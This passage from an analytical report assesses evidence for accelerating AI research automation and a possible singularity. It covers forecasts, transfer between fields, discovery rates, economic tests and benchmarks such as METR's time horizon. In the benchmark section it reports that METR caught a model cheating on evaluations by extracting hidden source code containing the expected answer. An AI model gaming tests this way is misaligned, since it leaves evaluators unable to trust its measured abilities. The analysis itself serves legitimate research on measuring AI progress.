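The first method assumes that research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, grows steadily with general capability, and that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further. Extending the automation levels also leaves out any further speed-up from AI. These forecasts therefore don't depend on a tightening loop, and they wouldn't be evidence of one if they came true. They depend on the recent trend lasting another year and on research taste improving as smoothly as benchmark scores. The shadow evaluations give some reason for doubt, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good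 engineers with poor research judgement.

The full model does include the loop. It simulates many futures under different assumptions about diminishing returns and other factors, and Lifland and colleagues discard every future in which AI has not sped up progress about 1.7-fold by November 2026. In the remaining futures, AI tends to have good research taste already, and further automation quickly adds to the pace. When they also require a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast dates move later.

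This filter makes the forecast very sensitive to the estimated speed-up. Under Kokotajlo's August assumptions, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4 percent. The forecasters were right to update sharply if the estimate is correct, but if it is too high, the filter has kept the most extreme futures because of a measurement error. METR would not be surprised by an overall pace of only 1.3 times the old one, and if Tadepalli's argument about research computing power is right, AI's own contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.4. Lifland and colleagues also investigated why their model had given the present speed-up such a low probability and reached no firm conclusion, yet the same model now supplies the earliest date.

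Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used a different method for coding in their August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They subtracted 1 from the uplift, estimated how long the remainder took to double, and extended that trend until AI could replace a company's programmers. They preferred this to using METR's time horizon because nobody knows what length of task would correspond to a fully automated programmer. This is sensible, but it makes the forecast depend on estimates of uplift, which the surveys and trials have not been able to measure precisely.

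### Replies to the forecasts

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the new evidence strong that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected. Davidson became only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, because that depends on whether the loop of AI improving AI can accelerate with a fixed amount of computing power.

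The loop depends on three links: a higher score on the capabilities index has to produce more AI research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to raise the score further. METR's result suggests that the first link is stronger than Davidson expected. The overall pace of progress is weaker evidence about the last link, because the pace can double while each further improvement gets harder to find. In the table of improvers and starting systems, this is the difference between learning that 10 has become 15 and learning that it has become 9.

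Sceptics can also point to the forecasters' record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and they raised the figure to about 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, the change from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same group now estimates that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Slow progress in 2025 is compatible with a sharp rise in 2026, but a forecast that has been too early before warrants some caution. The group deserves credit for publishing predictions precise enough to grade.

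Another reply is that the trend will run into a bottleneck. Anthropic describes a future in which its exponential curves turn out to be S-shaped, because more training doesn't produce good research judgement or because chips and energy run short. It considers this unlikely, since progress hasn't yet slowed in any of the abilities it measures. Mowshowitz likewise takes METR's report to mean that no observed bottleneck or strong diminishing returns would prevent further acceleration. This is weaker evidence against a bottleneck than it seems, because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks and because an S-curve looks exponential until it bends.

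Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that self-improving systems use to evaluate their own changes, from strongest (formal proof checkers) to weakest (a model's assessment of its own work). Systems with stronger signals have shown stronger self-improvement. If this pattern holds for whole generations of models, self-improvement could speed up quickly for work such as making code faster and much more slowly for choosing what to study, which might then become a bottleneck.

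People who find METR's report alarming still disagree about dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Repeating METR's assessment in spring 2027 might not show whether each generation shortens the next. In the simplified calculation's fastest case, the pace would be three times the old pace by April, still within the range METR considers plausible for October 2026. A swap test between this year's models and next year's could give an answer sooner, because researchers can run it as soon as the newer model exists and repeat it until chance no longer explains the difference.

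## Testing whether gains spread from AI research to other fields

A company could show that each of its models is better than the last at improving AI, even if they are no better at chemistry. A classical singularity requires the gains to spread to all fields. New models usually improve at many subjects at once, but this can happen in three ways, and some are stronger evidence than others that gains in AI research are spreading.

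### Three kinds of spread

When a new model improves in many fields at once, the simplest explanation is that the developer trained it on all of them. If it is better at law, chemistry and programming because the company bought exercises in all three, the gains haven't spread from one field to another. To rule this out, a developer could leave every exercise in one field, such as crystallography, out of the later stages of training for one generation, then check whether the new model improves on the old one in that field about as much as it does elsewhere. The developer can't exclude the field completely, because models first learn from enormous amounts of text on every subject.

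Companies sometimes present weaker evidence as if it answered this question. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI stressed that the model was general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. But it may still have practised a great deal of mathematics, so the result doesn't show how it would do in a field it had never practised.

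A skill learned in one field can also help in another. For example, a model that learns to check each step of a proof might start checking its chemistry calculations too. Researchers can test this by training a copy of a model on one field only and comparing it with the original in other fields.

Finally, better AI can raise the output of other sciences because scientists use it. To test this, an assessor can count a field's discoveries before and after better AI arrives, and compare the change with that in fields that barely use AI. Suppose discoveries rise by 50 percent in a field that relies on AI and by 20 percent in a similar field that doesn't. The 20 percent presumably has other causes, such as more funding, so AI has multiplied discoveries by only 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. Fields that barely use AI are getting hard to find. In the study of academic scientists by Liao and colleagues, 68 percent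 used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. An assessor may have to compare heavy use with light use instead.

### What training in one field does for another

Controlled studies usually start with mathematics because a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) began by testing more than 20 published models that developers had tuned for reasoning. In most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains had not spread to other fields.

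They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. Another learned through reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct final answer. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Tasks | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
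| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues report 60.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.) Both methods helped with other reasoning tasks, but imitation made the model much worse at simpler tasks, such as answering questions in a conversation.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index:

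index = 100 × (average relative gain in other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

For reinforcement learning, the index was about 80 for other reasoning tasks, which overstates how much of the gain carried over. The index depends heavily on one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 percent. Without that benchmark, it falls to about 15. The model may have started at 10.7 percent partly because it had trouble giving answers in the expected form, which almost any training could fix. Some skill did transfer, since the other three scores rose by 15 points for science questions, 11 for programming and 3 for medical questions.

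Whether gains spread to other fields also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave two models the same reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved programming but not every other task.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the strategies that training rewards. They compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, and the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three approaches, while the trained model used binary search all 16 times. Performance in another field improves if the favoured strategies also work there and falls if the field needs strategies that training made rare.

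Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained copies of a small model on four different fields, and each copy gained about 20 points on the same mathematics test. But scores on logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on logic and puzzles. The shared gain in mathematics most likely came from something the different kinds of training have in common, such as practice at working through a problem at length. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several answers. Those that practised on mathematics also got better at picking code, but practice on code helped only a little with mathematics.

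This counts somewhat against the singularity claim, because gains would have to spread from AI research, which is largely programming. But these studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far smaller than the leading models, and none trained a model on AI research itself. A company could train one of its own models on AI research and then test it on biology.

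### Discovery rates in security, mathematics and algorithms

The most direct evidence on the output of other fields is METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush published in August. They used AI agents to collect every public series of discoveries they could find, then looked for a change around January 2026. Cunningham and Rush warn that the data probably still contains mistakes.

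| Series | Earlier rate | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a data transfer program | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Security flaws in Microsoft products | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
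| Solutions to Ben Green's 100 open problems in mathematics | Just under 2 a year | 2 and a half by August |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No visible change |

The discovery of security flaws has accelerated sharply. AI's role is clearest in the small projects. At least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws are confirmed AI discoveries. Only 1.3 percent of Microsoft's reports credit AI, but we don't know how many others it helped with.

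The additional flaws may also matter less than the earlier ones, because serious flaws have increased more slowly than minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws was 45 percent higher than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10 percent. Attackers sometimes take months or years to exploit a flaw, so that gap could still close. Spending has increased too, with Anthropic alone donating up to $100 million in model use for finding and fixing flaws. To tell how much of the increase came from better AI rather than more spending, an assessor would need to know how many serious flaws were found per dollar. In November, after METR's study, OpenAI announced that an autonomous system had found, confirmed and written fixes for 948 flaws in Linux.

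METR considers an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. The number of papers is a poor guide, because AI makes papers easier to write, even those that contain little. Lists of open problems are better, since mathematicians chose the problems in advance. On the five lists of major problems that METR checked, AI had helped solve three problems or parts of problems in 2026. Solutions to the much longer list of Erdős's problems also seem to have accelerated, but the dates are unreliable, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR can't explain.

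METR tracked seven series of algorithmic progress, including chess, file compression and the time needed to train small models, and found no clear acceleration. AI set the latest official record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by about 23 percent, but human programmers had made improvements of that size before.

The flat trend in algorithms counts against the expectation that gains will spread from AI research, because improving algorithms is the closest of the three fields to AI research. METR suggests that AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. This is plausible for training methods, and Anthropic restricts how much its public models help with AI development. It is less plausible for a chess program, which competes in public and which AI companies have little reason to keep secret. METR also suggests that people may have spent less on AI for these problems,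 that the problems may be harder for AI, or that the data may be worse. Researchers could test the spending explanation by giving agents a large budget for improving Stockfish.

Cunningham and Rush looked for changes within each series but didn't compare them with fields that AI has barely touched, so some of the increase in mathematics could have other causes. In security, a several-fold jump within months is hard to explain without AI, though AI's effect may have been indirect, since people who feared AI attacks may have searched harder.

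### The results of autumn 2026

METR's count for mathematics was soon out of date. In August, six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize, were still open. In September, AI agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture implies that waves can focus very intensely only for a short time. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a Chinese news report, mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The models proved it in every dimension by constructing a new auxiliary equation, which also settled two other well-known conjectures. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and the next day had a version that the proof checker Lean could verify.

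People needed longer to absorb the result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. AI can therefore speed up the discovery of proofs while human understanding becomes the bottleneck. That bottleneck matters less if the next AI can build on the proof without waiting for people.

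The same announcement contained a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Hundreds of papers had assumed this hypothesis. Other researchers soon used the disproof to attack some encryption systems slightly faster than before, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers that reviews such discoveries. This is a small example of a gain spreading between fields, and it happened because people could use the result, regardless of what the model itself had learned.

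CIRG's main subject was a separate set of results by unreleased Claude models. As Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported, Anthropic published them on 30 November. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and some new encryption systems rely on problems about them that should be hard even for quantum computers. Claude found a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with additional structure. For these, the number of steps grows roughly like

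n^(c × log n)

where n measures the size of each structured part and c stays fixed. For large n this is far below exponential growth, which is what makes the result important in theory. In practice c matters a great deal. With n at 256 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 2^64 steps if c is 1 but 2^1024 if c is 16. CIRG estimates that breaking even the weakest versions of the current American standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks. It expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will threaten real systems. Claude's other findings strengthen the case for encryption based on lattices without that structure.

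For physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but few if any physicists could attempt problems in so many specialities. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the experts had made the mistakes.

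Astra still solved 46 problems without internet access, even though many of them depend on formulas from specialist papers. It had evidently memorised much of the physics literature, so physics was far from a held-out field. Chandra and colleagues also chose problems whose answers are easy to verify, and left out important open questions. Most of the chosen problems require applying known methods to a new case.

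When Chandra and colleagues wrote, no AI agent had led a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They point out that before a physicist can do a precise calculation, someone has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something they can calculate. In their experience, agents are bad at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original one is too hard. Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify this impression, but the weakness resembles the poor judgement agents show in open-ended AI research.

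OpenAI's October announcement may be a counterexample. It included a proposed proof that the theory of the force that binds quarks together exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. Lean had verified the announced results in mathematics and computer science, but physicists, including a Nobel laureate, were still reviewing this proof.

The autumn results cover many subjects. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds geometry, group theory and the theory of error-correcting codes, among others. But in nearly all the tasks, the AI got a precise question and someone could check the answer without doing an experiment. The results show that AI can now do this kind of work across many subjects. Developers train their models on mathematics directly, though, so the gains may not have come from skill at AI research.

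### Why fields with checkable answers come first

A program that can check answers helps train a model and pick the best of its attempts. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed this with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. According to OpenAI's summary, they saw AI as especially helpful for the many lesser-known problems where answers can be checked reliably, while the most advanced research still depended on human judgement.

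Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of success. After 230 attempts, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one has worked, and a proof checker can pick it out within minutes. Without a checker, experts have to read all 230 attempts to find about two good ones. If each attempt needs a three-month experiment and the laboratory can run ten at a time, testing them all takes almost six years.

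Better judgement would help the laboratory much more than additional attempts. If 10 percent of the AI's ideas worked, 22 attempts would be enough for the same 90 percent chance, and the laboratory could test them in nine months. An AI can therefore be very productive in mathematics with a low success rate, but it needs good ideas to speed up laboratory science by a similar factor. So progress in choosing experiments would be better evidence that gains are spreading widely than another famous proof would be.

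We also see acceleration first in fields where results are easy to check because progress there is easiest to measure. METR observes that when a field has a single number for progress, that number generally comes from problems whose solutions are easy to validate. Physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another's work by its quality, so AI could be speeding up some of their fields without the change appearing in any public data series.

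### Sciences that depend on experiments

AI has sped up parts of biology research. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes how researchers at the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research used thousands of OpenAI's agents to analyse data from millions of mouse brain cells. The agents took 32 minutes and suggested biological mechanisms that might explain the effects of disrupting certain genes. But people had already done the experiments that produced the data, and scientists still have to test the suggested mechanisms. If analysis takes three months of a two-year project, finishing it in half an hour shortens the project by only an eighth.

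OpenAI also introduced a benchmark in November with 100 tasks from everyday laboratory biology, such as interpreting raw experimental data. A high score would show that an AI can help with laboratory work, but not that laboratories are discovering more. Scientists' optimism is no substitute for counting discoveries either. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial also expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down.

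METR's study has no data on discoveries over time in biology, chemistry or materials. Anyone collecting such data would have to count confirmed results, because an AI can propose thousands of new compounds in an afternoon. For materials, a good measure might be the number of compounds each year that an independent laboratory has made and found to have the predicted property. Researchers should compare this count with the laboratories' budgets and with similar work that makes little use of AI. The count would lag behind the AI by at least the time needed to make and measure a compound, so a flat count in 2026 would not be strong evidence that the models of 2026 are useless for chemistry.

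### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If gains spread to every field, the economy should eventually grow faster. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asked what economists would see if that were happening. He defines the singularity as the point at which the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year. In an earlier version of the paper, Nordhaus (2017) applied six tests to American data up to about 2015.

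The tests come from a model in which information capital, such as computers and software, improves rapidly, while all other inputs, mainly labour, grow slowly. As with researchers and chips, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is below 1, the economy always needs the slow input, and even extremely good computers eventually stop adding to growth. If it is above 1, information capital can replace labour. Its share of income then grows, and growth keeps accelerating because the economy can use its output to produce more information capital.

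Even then, the acceleration can take decades. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, in which capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year. Growth took off after about 70 years. Wages also eventually grew very quickly, even though workers received a shrinking share of income.

| Test | Result in the 2017 version |
|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | Unclear, because estimates are close to 1 |
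| Is productivity growth accelerating? | No |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, but the singularity is about 100 years away on this trend |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | No |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, but the singularity is more than 100 years away on this trend |
| Are productivity gains hidden by poor measurement? | No |

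For the last test, Nordhaus looked at industries outside information technology. If better computers were helping them in ways that official figures missed, their productivity should have grown unusually fast, but in general it had not. He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending toward goods whose prices were falling rapidly. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, they had shifted slightly away from such goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the published article, summarises this as not before 2100.

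These dates are much weaker evidence than the tests. They come from extending slow trends that began before modern AI, while anyone who claims a singularity is predicting that such trends will break.

### Updating the tests

Anyone can repeat two of the tests using official statistics on productivity and labour's share of income. The important comparison is with the old trend, under which labour's share would reach a record low every year even if AI had no effect. Nordhaus's projection implies that capital received about 40 percent of income in American business outside farming in 2015, and that its share was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate, capital's share would reach about 45 percent in 2026 and labour's would fall to about 55 percent.

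In Nordhaus's simulation, faster growth becomes obvious once capital receives about 80 percent of income. To reach that level by 2040, capital's share would have to rise by 2.5 points a year from 2026, five times as fast as before. Two or three years of increases that large would be strong evidence of a new cause, though not necessarily AI. Housing and measurement errors can also raise capital's share, and Nordhaus thinks both may have exaggerated the earlier increase. Comparisons over time also need a single definition, because labour's share of income in the whole economy, which includes housing and government, differs from its share of business income.

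Productivity growth is harder to interpret because it varies so much. If it normally differs from its average by about one percentage point in a given year, it would take about eight years of data to reliably detect a lasting rise from 2 to 3 percent. A rise to 5 percent would be detectable after about a year, but 5 percent is still far below Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent. A single year of growth between 1 and 3 percent is therefore compatible with both steady growth and the early stages of an acceleration.

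### Why the economy reacts late

An industry can change completely without much effect on national figures. If a sector produces 2 percent of a country's output and its productivity growth jumps from 5 to 30 percent a year, national growth rises by only half a percentage point. Research can also advance without raising output, since a proof about focusing waves, for example, adds nothing to output until someone finds a use for it.

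Other industries also need time to adopt AI. Nordhaus notes that businesses took years or decades to learn how to use steam and electricity. A company may have to reorganise its work, retrain its staff and wait for regulators before a better model saves it any money. Investment in chips and data centres can also rise years before AI increases productivity in other industries.

The tests could therefore all stay negative while AI research was already accelerating. People who expect an explosion driven by software alone can accept all of Nordhaus's results, because such an explosion could start and finish inside a few companies within a year. Sceptics can reply that a classical singularity requires the gains to spread to all fields, so it hasn't happened if they never leave those companies. Both are right, so the economic tests are useful for confirming a singularity but not for early warning.

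Comparing industries might give an earlier answer than national totals. If AI is raising productivity, growth should speed up first in work like programming and customer support, and later in construction or nursing. That order would help distinguish AI's effect from a general boom, which would lift most industries at about the same time. The gains would count as spreading only if the later industries then caught up, which would probably require better robots as well as better software.

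## Whether any accepted benchmark or official threshold tracks this

Economic statistics would change too late to serve as a warning, and figures on code, working time and uplift each cover only part of a singularity claim. An assessor would prefer one accepted measure that every company reports, or an official threshold that triggers a warning. METR and OpenAI have proposed measures closely related to AI taking over research, and three leading developers have included thresholds for AI research automation in their safety policies.

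### Four demands on a measure

A good measure would cover the whole research cycle, from choosing a question to deciding what the result means. If it covered only the steps in between, AI could get a perfect score while people still made the decisions that set the pace. A good measure would also record human input, since an agent that needed forty corrections to finish a project can get the same final score as one that needed none.

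A benchmark that tracked this would show whether a model that has got better at AI research has also got better at chemistry without separate training. It would also leave room for scores to keep rising, because scores already close to the maximum would level off during the acceleration the test is meant to detect.

| Measure | Whole research cycle | Human input | Transfer | Room at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
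| METR's time horizon | No, every task comes with a fixed goal | No | Partly, through separate horizons for other fields | No, unreliable above 16 hours |
| METR's expenditure horizon | No, one optimisation task so far | Partly, as the cost of human improvements | No | Yes, while the task leaves room to improve |
| METR's November 2026 tests | Partly, with some tasks that need judgement | No | No | More than before |
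| OpenAI's self-improvement index | Partly, but people choose every problem | No | No | Little, because some scores have a ceiling |
| Capabilities indexes (ECI, AECI) | No | No | No, they merge many fields into one number | Yes, if someone keeps adding harder benchmarks |

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon comes closest to being a generally accepted benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

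METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and a program checks the results. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, roughly of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

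where t is the time the task takes people, H is the time horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and H is 16 hours, the model completes 80 percent of four-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and a third of 32-hour tasks.

A 16-hour horizon describes a task's difficulty by the time a person would need, not how long an agent can work alone, as people often assume. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The human time is also for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than a colleague who knows the code.

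METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's revised figures, puts the newer growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. A singularity would also shorten the doubling time, but the essay attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning and expects it to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizable part of computing budgets. The two estimates also come from different tests, because METR removed flawed tasks and added longer ones for the revision.

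Kwa and colleagues tested for a singularity-like curve by comparing how well an exponential and a hyperbola fit the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025. A hyperbola reaches infinity on a particular date, as the growth equation does when r is above 1. The exponential fit much better. But AI contributed little to research in those years, so the result doesn't show which curve fits the models of 2026.

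The time horizon fails the first demand because its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, come with defined success criteria, so an agent never has to find a question worth asking. When METR graded agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, their performance dropped substantially. The measure does somewhat better on transfer, since METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. But those trends could also come from developers training on every field at once.

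### Why the scale gives out

METR estimated the time horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that interval spans about 11 months of progress. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The problem is a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Suppose a test has ten eight-hour tasks and nothing longer. Under the curve above, a model would complete an average of 6.7 tasks with a 16-hour horizon, 8 with a 32-hour horizon, and 8.9 with a 64-hour horizon. A model that gets lucky on a single task could therefore appear to have doubled its horizon. Running each task six times helps only a little, because models tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every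 time on others.

Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
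| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but an evaluator who relies on the past trend when measurements are inconclusive will have trouble noticing when progress departs from it.

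Longer tasks would extend the scale for a while, but they are expensive to calibrate. Timing three people on each of ten 200-hour tasks at $100 an hour would cost $600,000 and take each person five weeks per task. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months from 16 hours, it will pass 700 hours in early 2028. A task that long would take a person more than four months of full-time work, so the horizon would double before METR had finished timing anyone. Evaluators would then have to estimate human times instead of measuring them.

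### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which measures an agent's ability to optimise something in terms of money and doesn't require timing people on ever longer tasks. The Decoder explains it as the point at which agents become more expensive than people. An agent with a short horizon finds a few cheap improvements and then wastes money, while one with a long horizon keeps finding improvements that would cost more to get from people.

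METR illustrated the idea with the NanoGPT speedrun, in which its agents levelled off after spending a few thousand dollars while people kept making progress. A cost comparison is well suited to judging when companies will replace researchers, and the scale has no fixed upper limit as long as the program can still get faster. It also captures the main weakness of hill-climbing agents, running out of ideas.

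But the measure depends on prices as well as ability. If a developer halves its prices, the comparison with people changes even though the agent's ideas are no better. The human side changes too, since each further improvement to a well-optimised program is harder to find. The speedrun also covers only one narrow part of AI research, in which the goal is a single number that a program can check.

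METR's paper also leaves out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which came out after the models it tested. Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and needs 26 percent fewer steps for similar performance. Both improvements should help an agent stay cheaper than people for longer, so the published result probably understates what current models can do.

### METR's tests of research judgement

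METR's time horizon update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that the update added some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended.

In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers, who do this kind of research for a living, graded the designs. Newsroom America reported that they found none of them useful, although METR's own wording, "borderline-useful", is milder. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

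These tests come closer to the whole research cycle than the others because an agent has to decide what is worth measuring. They are also somewhat harder to saturate, since models evidently still have a lot to learn. But experts have to grade each answer, which limits the number of attempts, and they can disagree about what counts as useful. If the pass mark is "useful to METR", the result could stay at zero for several generations of models while designs improve from hopeless to nearly good enough. A graded scale would show that progress. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

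Neither the old tasks nor the new ones measure how much people contribute in practice. A model might design poor evaluations by itself but excellent ones with ten minutes of advice from a researcher. Its performance with advice could matter more for the pace of research inside a company.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI combines several tests of AI research ability into a single index. The tests cover debugging, making code and training recipes more efficient, running machine learning experiments and improving another model. The Decoder reported a gain of 16.2 points, from 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5 to 57.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI hasn't published the internal tasks or how much each test counts, so outsiders can't calculate the index for another company's models or tell which tests produced the gain.

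The system card for GPT-5.6, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's abilities and risks, lists five tests that match this description.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | Find the causes of 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours to days to fix |
| KernelGen | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one chip |
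| PostTrainBench Lite | Choose data and methods to improve a small model in five hours |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning problems, including competition problems from 2025 and 2026 |

The debugging test is the most convincing of these, because the bugs come from OpenAI's own experiments and the human effort is known. It resembles work that agents already do at the company. PostTrainBench Lite goes further, since the model has to plan a series of experiments. OpenAI found that its models often relied on a few strategies and couldn't yet reliably design full training recipes. It also cautions that success on NanoGPT doesn't show that a model could design and run training at the scale of OpenAI's leading products.

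The scoring limits how much acceleration the index could show. On NanoGPT, the score is the share of training time that the model eliminates:

score = (old time − new time) / old time

The best human solution scores 72.38 percent, meaning that training runs 3.6 times as fast. Each further doubling of speed adds fewer points than the last: the first would raise the score to 86 percent and the second to 93. On this scale, the 3-fold and 52-fold speed-ups that Anthropic reported for its own training task would score 67 and 98 percent.

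PostTrainBench Lite has a stricter cap. A model scores 100 percent if the system it trains matches a version that the original developers tuned, and it gets no extra credit for beating that version, even by inventing a far better training method. The index could therefore rise more slowly while the models' research ability improved faster.

OpenAI has already had to replace older tests. One was nearly saturated, and another contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. Replacing tests keeps the index useful for comparing models from the same year, but if the tests change between generations, a 16-point gain in one year may not represent the same improvement as a 16-point gain in the next.

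Later system cards add little to the series. OpenAI reported in the card for the August versions of GPT-5.6 that neither reaches its "High" threshold for self-improvement. In its more recent cards, Anthropic instead estimates the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was at least 1.5 times the old pace in the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model, and METR's data on unreleased models then raised it to 1.9.

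To assess Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, plus a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic staff. It found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Both conclusions are useful, but METR reached them through expert judgement of mixed evidence, without an accepted scale.

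### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Toner and her colleagues held a workshop in July 2025, and their January 2026 report on it found existing benchmarks insufficient for tracking the automation of AI research. They also warned that new data might not end the disagreement between people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who see AI as an ordinary software tool.

This can happen because the two groups make the same predictions for a long time. Suppose AI comes to do 90 percent of research tasks and progress speeds up only slightly. One side will say that an explosion will start once AI can do the last 10 percent, and the other will say that the last 10 percent was always the hard part. If the pace does increase, the first side can explain it as the start of the loop and the second as another improvement in tools.

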